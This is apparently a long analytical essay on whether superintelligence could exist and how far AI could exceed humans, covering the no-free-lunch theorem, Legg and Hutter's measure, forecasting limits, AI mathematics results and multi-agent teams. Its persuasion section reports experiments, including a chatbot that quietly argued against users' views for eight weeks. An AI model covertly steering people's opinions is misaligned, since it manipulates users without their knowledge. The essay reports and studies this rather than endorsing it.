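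According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values among the options of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. The row of boxes fails this test because moving the single prize from the right-hand box to the middle one creates an arrangement that never occurs. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements pass, and with ten boxes, only 2,047 of about 10^308 do. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people face in practice are also unlikely to pass. Real problems have structure, in that similar molecules often behave similarly and tomorrow's physics resembles today's.

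Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against dismissing the theorem because some problems are more likely than others. Wolpert, who first proved such theorems, never claimed that all problems are equally likely, and he points out that showing they are not does not tell anyone which method to use. A method works well only if it suits the problems it meets. A searcher who wrongly believed that prizes were usually in the boxes on the left would do worse than one who opened boxes at random. A superintelligence would therefore need assumptions that fit the real world, and it could not justify them by logic alone.

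People need such assumptions too, which is the main weakness in Chollet's use of the theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, a human does no better than an octopus or a random guesser. If that average ruled out machines more intelligent than humans, it would also rule out humans being more intelligent than octopuses.

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another in a world with regularities. The simplest method always gives heads a probability of 73 percent, which is ideal for one biased coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is better because it can learn any fixed bias from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. But it does not notice patterns. If the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads,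 while a person soon predicts every flip correctly. Solomonoff induction, at the top of this ordering, is an idealised method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and favours those with short programs. No real computer can carry it out in full, but it would eventually spot regularities that no human could, and nothing in the theorem places humans at the top of the ordering.

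Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept more of Chollet's argument. They deny that human intelligence is general. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can play far better. They also argue that a system with finite energy does better to concentrate on a limited set of tasks than to spread itself over infinitely many. They still want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, as well as at useful things humans can't do, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. They object to the word "general", and their chess example suggests how far a machine can surpass the best human.

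### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence is the wrong thing to study. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, they say that power is what matters, and define it as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Vinding, they attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and tools, and they regard AI as another technology that can make people more powerful.

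Power in this sense is close to effective intelligence, and reasoning well does not guarantee it. A machine could reason superbly and still change almost nothing if it had no laboratory, money or internet connection, and a dull person could change a great deal by commanding an army.

But the results people get from a tool can depend on their intelligence. Two people with identical excavators will dig a straight trench at nearly the same speed, however much they differ in intelligence, but with identical computers one may write a worthless program and the other a new search engine. Likewise, a chemist who picks better candidates will find more useful drugs with the same laboratory. An AI that uses the same tools better is therefore more powerful whenever the result depends heavily on the user's choices. How often it does is the earlier question of how far thinking can substitute for physical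 work. The answer affects how much a superintelligence could do, but not whether one could exist.

The distinction also leaves open whose power is growing. People who control an AI can use its abilities, but they and the AI together are not always more capable than the AI alone. Garfinkel and colleagues also parody the assumption that they must be, with the argument that no machine could be larger than that same machine and a human together. Adding a person always increases size, but it can reduce ability if the person overrules a better decision-maker. If the person always accepts the machine's decisions, the pair is exactly as good as the machine, and the person contributes only the authority to stop it. The combination can therefore be as powerful as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest while the machine does all the important thinking.

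### People as universal explainers

In the 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. If understanding is a form of computation and human brains are universal, no mind could have an idea that is permanently beyond human reach. Another mind could only think faster or remember more, and people can use computers to increase their speed and memory.

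If humans surpassed chimpanzees by crossing a threshold and becoming universal explainers, nothing could surpass humans in the same way. This would weaken Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees.

Even so, Deutsch concedes a great deal by allowing for differences in speed and memory. A problem that took Bostrom's ten-thousand-times-faster mind one year would take a person ten thousand years, about twice as long as people have had writing. The person could solve it in principle, but that would be of no practical use. Kelly notes that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. He uses this to argue against the hope of reproducing human thought in silicon, but it counts equally against the claim that humans are the equals of any faster mind.

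Goldfeder and colleagues report a similar dispute about the brain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have defended the idea that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a universal computer, meaning that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if this is true, people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

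Universality also does not mean that all minds use their speed and memory equally well. The same laptop can run a weak chess program or one that beats every grandmaster. Deutsch could answer that people can learn better ways of thinking, just as a laptop can load a better program. That is true of methods people can learn in a lifetime and carry out at human speed. If a method needs a computer, the computer does most of the computation, and people may use the answer for years before they understand it.

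If Deutsch is right, humans could understand any discovery an AI made, given enough time to study it. That would rule out the most extreme version of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but an AI with superior speed, memory and methods could still be superintelligent in the usual sense.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter tried to replace these disputes about words with a formula. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated world. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's universal intelligence is

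Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. In words, an agent's intelligence is its expected success in each environment, added up over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

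Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and intelligence tests treat that as the right answer because its rule is simpler than a formula such as 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which produces the same four numbers and then 58. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the measure.

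The definition ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. One that records which actions brought rewards, and usually repeats the best of them, scores higher. It even outscores Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Kasparov at chess, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Agents that remember more of the past or plan further ahead score higher still. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank and suggested that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The definition gives "more intelligent than a human" a precise meaning and no reason to think that humans are near the top.

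However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to turn the definition into a practical test, but a computer can only approach the true value in the limit. The measure also doesn't account for the computing resources an agent uses, so an impossibly large table of precomputed answers would score as well as an efficient mind that gave the same answers.

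The weights are also open to criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An agent could therefore score well while failing in nearly all complex environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

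A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter knew this, but expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference to highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unsuitable choice can change the ranking almost completely. Someone can design a language in which a very short program describes a world that permanently withholds all rewards from any agent that departs from one chosen way of behaving. An agent that happens to behave that way can then score close to the maximum, while AIXI, judged by the new weights, can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective unless someone finds a natural choice of language, which nobody had done.

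Dominance avoids this problem, since an agent that does better in every environment scores higher whatever the weights. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any way of behaving, however foolish, some possible environment rewards it and punishes everything else. In an example from Legg and Hutter's own paper, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Answering yes wins the note, so a sensible person soon says yes every time, not knowing that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no to that note and survive.

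Chollet and Kelly are therefore right that no mind could be superior to humans in every conceivable world. But a superintelligence only has to be superior at work that people recognise as cognitive, in a world where past experience is usually a good guide. People could recognise that a machine proves theorems, designs drugs and plans projects far better than any human expert without having an exact score for its intelligence. The disputes about dimensions and weights make it hard to say how intelligent such a machine is, or exactly where superintelligence begins. Trade-offs, the need for tools and Deutsch's universality concern what such a mind could be like and what it could do, but they don't make the idea contradictory.

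## How far a single mind could exceed the best humans

Several writers expect, roughly, that a machine could be more intelligent than any person, but only slightly. They think the best humans already come close to the limit of what anyone could learn or predict from the available information, so even a perfect reasoner would do little better.

### Chollet's ball

In March 2026 posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. The ratio measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can use in new situations. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, not to making a tower taller, as many people imagine it. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more polishing changes little. He grants that clever people have not quite reached the bound, and that machines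 will think faster and remember more. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

A limit on how efficiently a mind learns does not limit how much it can achieve. Suppose a person learns 80 percent of the material in each book. A perfect learner would learn only 25 percent more from the same ten books. But a machine no more efficient than the person could read 10,000 books on different subjects and learn a thousand times as much as the person did from ten. Superintelligence means far better performance than humans', and a machine could achieve that with ordinary learning efficiency and much more experience.

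It is also unclear how close humans are to the bound. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff induction, the idealised method that Yudkowsky ranks highest. Towell accepts that humans come close to this optimum in learning from few examples, and cites their score of about 85 percent on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test this ability. That is weak evidence, because people wrote the puzzles for other people to solve, and a high score may show only that the puzzles suit human minds.

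Towell's main objection is that human intelligence is near its limit only on the kinds of problems that evolution tested. People can hold about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner must still think about them a few at a time, and some patterns appear only when many variables are considered together. For example, a disease might strike whenever an odd number of twenty genes are switched on, where each gene is on in half the population, independently of the others. Someone who compared patients seven genes at a time would find no connection between the genes and the disease, however good their notes were.

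Towell's real example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how all its parts interact, and biologists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades. Chollet could count AlphaFold as one more external tool. The claim that people with tools can do nearly anything a machine can would then still hold, but only because those tools would include machines that find patterns no person could.

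Smith similarly suggests that, across science as a whole, some parts of the world follow "cloud laws", regularities reliable enough to exploit but too complex for a person to grasp or explain. Teams of people could not overcome this limit, because each member has to put a pattern into words before anyone else can use it. Smith's main example is language. Researchers failed for decades to find simple rules behind it, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating the rules. He speculates that economies, plasmas and turbulent air may also follow such laws.

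Language shows that a regularity can exist without anyone being able to explain it. But it is a poor example of where a mind could exceed humans, because people already speak fluently without knowing the rules. Protein shapes are a better example, because nobody could predict them even by intuition.

### Irreducible error and chaos

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers far surpass people at chess, but think few real tasks are like chess. They argue that in many others, chance causes an irreducible error, which remains even when someone uses all the available information perfectly, and that trained humans are already close to it. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the forecasters work in teams with simple software. Their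 newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, repeats both predictions.

A small example shows how irreducible error works. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If p is the best probability that anyone could derive from the available information, and f is the forecast, the expected score is

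p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error, which disappears when f equals p. No forecaster can reduce the first term. If the favourite in each of many elections has a 70 percent chance of winning, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Someone who always says 50 percent will score 0.25, and a decent forecaster who says 60 percent will score 0.22. A superintelligence that says 70 percent will score 0.21, less than 5 percent better than the decent forecaster.

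New information can lower the best possible score. Suppose a poll shows that the favourite has a 95 percent chance in two-thirds of these elections and a 20 percent chance in the rest. The average chance is still 70 percent, but the best possible score falls to 0.085, an improvement more than twelve times as large as the one from perfect reasoning.

Outside such examples nobody knows p, so nobody can tell how much of a forecaster's error is irreducible. A cleverer analyst might work out from old voting records what the poll showed, in which case the error that everyone had blamed on chance was due to a failure of reasoning.

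Chaos limits prediction even in a world without chance. In a chaotic system tiny differences grow rapidly, so a small mistake in measuring the present becomes a large mistake about the future. Suppose errors double every day, and a weather forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,024 times as large as the smallest error the instruments allow. A perfect model will then give useful forecasts for ten days. A cruder model, whose flaws have the same effect as starting with an error eight times as large, will give them for seven. With the same instruments, greater intelligence could therefore improve on the cruder model by at most three days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only about ten more.

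Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply this to planning. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as expecting average weather for the season. Beyond that point, a brilliant forecaster has no advantage over a mediocre one. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to excel at work that people can evaluate soon after it is done, such as designing a bridge, but to have much less of an advantage in setting a company's strategy for the next decade.

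Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. On Swedish army entrance tests, men who headed companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, mayors 0.6 and doctors 1.2. But the heads of the smallest companies averaged only 0.4, so larger companies tend to have higher-scoring leaders. Ambition, contacts and luck also affect who gets to lead, so the scores of leaders are an uncertain guide to what a much more intelligent leader could do.

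Chaos limits prediction more than it limits success, because good long-term results do not always require long-term predictions. A driver cannot predict what every other car will do on a two-hour journey, but arrives by reacting to each one. Similarly, a machine that revised its plans every minute might outperform a board that met once a month, even if neither could predict more than a week ahead.

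### Where the limit lies

AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Evolution never selected people for forecasting elections accurately. There is also no single human level, since the best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a large city. In 1980, someone who took the best known performance as the limit would have set it at the level of professional pundits. By 2010 individual superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, had done better, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters had done better still.

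This history is a good reason to doubt that the current record is final. It does not show that much room for improvement remains, because records can keep falling as they approach a floor. In the election example, scores of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.215 would each set a new record while staying above a floor of 0.21. AI Futures Project concedes that the room for improvement in forecasting may be small.

Some people can forecast events much further ahead than others. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the limit on how far ahead events can be predicted, although the superforecasters may have been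 close to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to AI Futures Project in September 2025 that they had never meant a biological limit. They define human ability as what people can do with their tools, including AI, so it rises as the tools improve. Irreducible error is not fixed either, because better polls allow better forecasts. They claim that forecasting differs from chess, where a huge amount of calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract almost everything useful from the available data.

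This clears up a misunderstanding but makes the prediction harder to test. If the team may use an AI forecaster, it can copy the AI's answers and never lose. The prediction is meaningful only if the team's software is much simpler than the AI it competes against, as "simple automated tools" in the original version suggests.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, random members of the public raised support by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI by about 13.

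The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They still finished 4.1 points behind it. The researchers estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders separately, and none did better than the AI's average.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at about human length and speed. Normally it sent about 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and accuracy seemed to matter little. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. It was possible to do much better than the best humans at this task, but the AI did so by being faster, like Bostrom's speed superintelligence,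 and not by making better use of each word.

None of this tests whether AI can persuade people to act against their own self-interest. The closest test was an experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But these sums are small, and people who care about the charity may feel that giving serves their own interests. A better test would measure whether AI could talk people into a bad loan more often than a skilled fraudster could.

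The effects also faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Outside such experiments, an AI must also get people's attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points. The researchers point out that chatbots cannot force users to have such conversations, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.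 This experiment was also about political opinions, so it doesn't test the prediction about self-interest either.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections had the same difficulty. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7 percent of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbots replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people out of every 100,000 targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence about AI persuasion, because many other things affect elections and an advertisement is not a conversation. The low response rate is more informative, because even a superhuman persuader cannot change the mind of someone who never replies.

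### Forecasting world events

AI forecasting has improved very quickly and has probably caught up with the best humans. The main comparison is ForecastBench, which according to Epoch AI takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of events and prices. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this had probably happened.

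Live forecasting tournaments give similar evidence. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times reports that in September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* because ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with superforecasters who took part only once, in 2024. The institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, and only a new contest on the same questions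 would settle it.

AI forecasting systems seem to have caught up with human forecasters mainly by doing more research. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. He still thinks AI has worse judgment than people, but he now thinks judgment matters less than he once did. Human forecasters often rely on judgment only because a full analysis would take too long.

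Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, because it allows for AI matching trained humans. It will be wrong if AI goes on to beat teams of superforecasters by a clear margin. If AI's scores instead level off near the superforecasters' scores, that would be good evidence that both are close to the irreducible error.

Comparisons with prediction markets hint that the floor on forecasting error may be near. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current market price, which combines the judgments of everyone betting. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 human and machine forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

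Trading results suggest otherwise. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and the company FutureSearch gained 6 percent on $100,000 in about three months. Both findings could be true, because a trader can choose to bet only on questions where the price looks wrong, while a forecaster on ForecastBench is scored on every question. But people hear more about winning traders than losing ones, so a few large profits are weak evidence of skill.

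Most of these tests also use ordinary questions that are answered within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a market crash. Nobody yet knows how well AI can forecast decades ahead. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, shortly before it solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

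### Hurricanes

The atmosphere is the standard example of a chaotic system, but hurricane forecasts have improved. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, whose three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. If errors doubled every day, as in the earlier example, gaining a day would be equivalent to halving the initial error.

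The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared an AI model's storm forecasts with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Through early September of the 2026 season, the model predicted the paths of storms five days ahead up to 30 percent more accurately than the official forecasts, and predicted their strength about as well.

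Official forecasts come from trained people with excellent software, so this is close to the contest Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but for weather rather than politics. Part of the experts' remaining error was clearly reducible. But the improvement also fits Barak and Edelman's view, because the model gained about a day and still could not predict a hurricane months in advance.

### Mathematics

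Mathematicians need no laboratory, so if human reasoning were close to its limit, better reasoners should find little to add to mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and sixteen times the rate of the best previous year, when mathematicians resolved four.

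Many people had tried to solve these problems, so the results show that it is possible to go far beyond what the whole profession had achieved, not just its best individual members. They are weaker evidence about a single mind, because some came from large groups of AI agents. Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to AI. Clifford Sosin, a writer quoted by Noahpinion, groups it with programming as a subject where a reasoner can easily check an answer and get far without new facts. He thinks most important questions are about complex systems, where better reasoning cannot replace contact with reality.

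The Jacobian conjecture is a closer test of what one mind can do, because a single AI model found the counterexample. The conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, is about functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can always reverse the function, so no two inputs can give the same output. The counterexample is a function in three dimensions, and anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

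Finding the function was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) considered it highly unlikely that a brute-force search through a huge number of candidates would have found the function. If he is right, the AI had a good way of choosing where to look, which generations of mathematicians had not found.

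## Whether large numbers of AI copies remove the collective limit

If a society's achievements depend mainly on how many solutions its members can propose, test and share, more members should help. Human societies add members slowly, because raising and educating a mathematician takes about 25 years. An AI company with enough chips can start another copy of a trained model in minutes, with all the skills of the original. But ten thousand copies may be much less useful than ten thousand able colleagues, because the copies can get in one another's way or all make the same mistake.

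### A society or a superintelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the next leap in intelligence will come from many minds interacting. They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds, while individual brains stayed much the same. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate for longer than any of them lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the whole economy, so in their view the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

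They expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent (an AI program that plans and acts over many steps) could copy itself to tackle a hard problem, divide the work among the copies and combine their results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same. With billions of people and eventually trillions of agents working together, intelligence would grow like a city. Policies against a single godlike machine would then target "a technology that may never exist".

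Someone who expects superintelligence can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a company of AI copies is a superintelligence. A capable enough company would meet both Bostrom's definition and that of Genewein and colleagues.

The two readings predict much the same abilities but differ over whether the copies would act as one and whether people would remain among them. Evans and colleagues themselves observe that a corporation or a state can act as a single agent that none of its members fully controls, so a team with many members can still act as a unit. They also expect people to stay involved, but the history they describe shows only that powerful systems have had many members, not that any of those members must be human.

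### Societies inside a single model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which found something like a society inside individual AI models. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to several ordinary chat models and to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Another AI then searched the working for signs of conversation, such as asking a question and answering it, switching to another point of view, or objecting to an earlier step.

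DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of the chat model built on the same base, and about 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. Both figures are adjusted for the greater length of R1's reasoning.

To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers intervened in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. (Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) The model's success rate on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction lowered the rate to 23.8 percent.

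They also trained small models on the same game, rewarding correct answers in the required format. One model began to question and contradict itself more often, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than those that had first practised on monologues with the same correct answers. After 150 training steps, one model succeeded about 40 percent of the time when it had started with dialogues and 18 percent when it had started with monologues.

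These experiments are good evidence that raising objections and trying other approaches helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that the model contains a society. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results and backtrack more, which a careful person working alone also does when a result seems wrong. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. That goes too far, because the intervention used a small model and an arithmetic game.

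If the finding holds generally, it weakens the case against a superintelligent individual, because a single model could supply its own critics and gain some of the benefits of a group.

### What large teams of agents have done

Dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, translating its proof into a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that the copies took 11 days, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code. Several earlier attempts had failed because the copies lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that shows how they depend on one another.

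Such a tree lets agents work out of order. To prove that A follows from B, an agent needs only the exact statement of B, so another agent can work on B at the same time. But if B is false, the first agent's work is useless. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

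Anthropic later repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, which finished in 28.7 hours. A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how they organised themselves. One agent led the other 999. Within ten minutes it had set up a shared database for assigning tasks and recording results. It first divided the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. It then postponed the 47 that looked too hard and moved almost all the agents to ten easier ones, which took about 70 minutes. For the hardest theorem, about 750 agents built a tree of 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep.

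The second team was about nine times as fast as the first, but it had advantages besides its size. It used a newer model, and Anthropic gave it the 60 main statements and 47 small results from the earlier run.

The company Axiom Math used a fleet of agents to formalise the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages. The formalisation runs to some 16 million lines of code. An employee quoted in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* says the agents had a loose hierarchy and found their own tasks.

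Formalisation suits large teams unusually well, because people have already found the argument and know its main parts. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician with a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's success. The Navier–Stokes problem is a better test of discovery, since the agents had no published solution to follow.

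OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes that effort. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, and others to find one that breaks down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a similar problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding program Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such ideas found the solution 88 hours after the effort began.

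Credit for the result is disputed because OpenAI started working on it after hearing rumours about related unpublished work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The agents also built on human culture. They could read a stored copy of the internet. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with realising that an outside force, which most experts left out of the problem, might make the equations break down. OpenAI's staff decided which problems to pursue and when groups should share ideas. They switched to a better version of the model partway through, so nobody can tell how much the number of agents contributed. The Euler result suggests that a hundred agents might have achieved a lot.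 Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the larger effort in the "millions of dollars".

### The cost of coordination

A team of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 10,000 agents form 49,995,000. If every pair in the larger team exchanged one message, each agent would write or read 9,999 messages.

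OpenAI's agents communicated far less than that. They sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 270 per agent, roughly three an hour. If each message had one recipient, at least 94 percent of pairs of agents never communicated directly. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 48,000 per message, so they seem to have worked mostly separately.

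A team can avoid most of these channels by sending everything through a coordinator, but then the coordinator may have too much to read. A coordinator that received all 2.7 million messages over 88 hours would get more than eight a second. A shared database like the one in the second Fermat project works better at this size, because each agent looks up only what it needs.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured coordination overhead in teams of 1 to 32 AI agents that built web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, but use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because tokens per agent don't measure the speed or quality of the work.

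### Shared mistakes

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the value of asking many of them for an opinion. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With independent errors, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Correlated agents are therefore only as good as a smaller number of independent ones:

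effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

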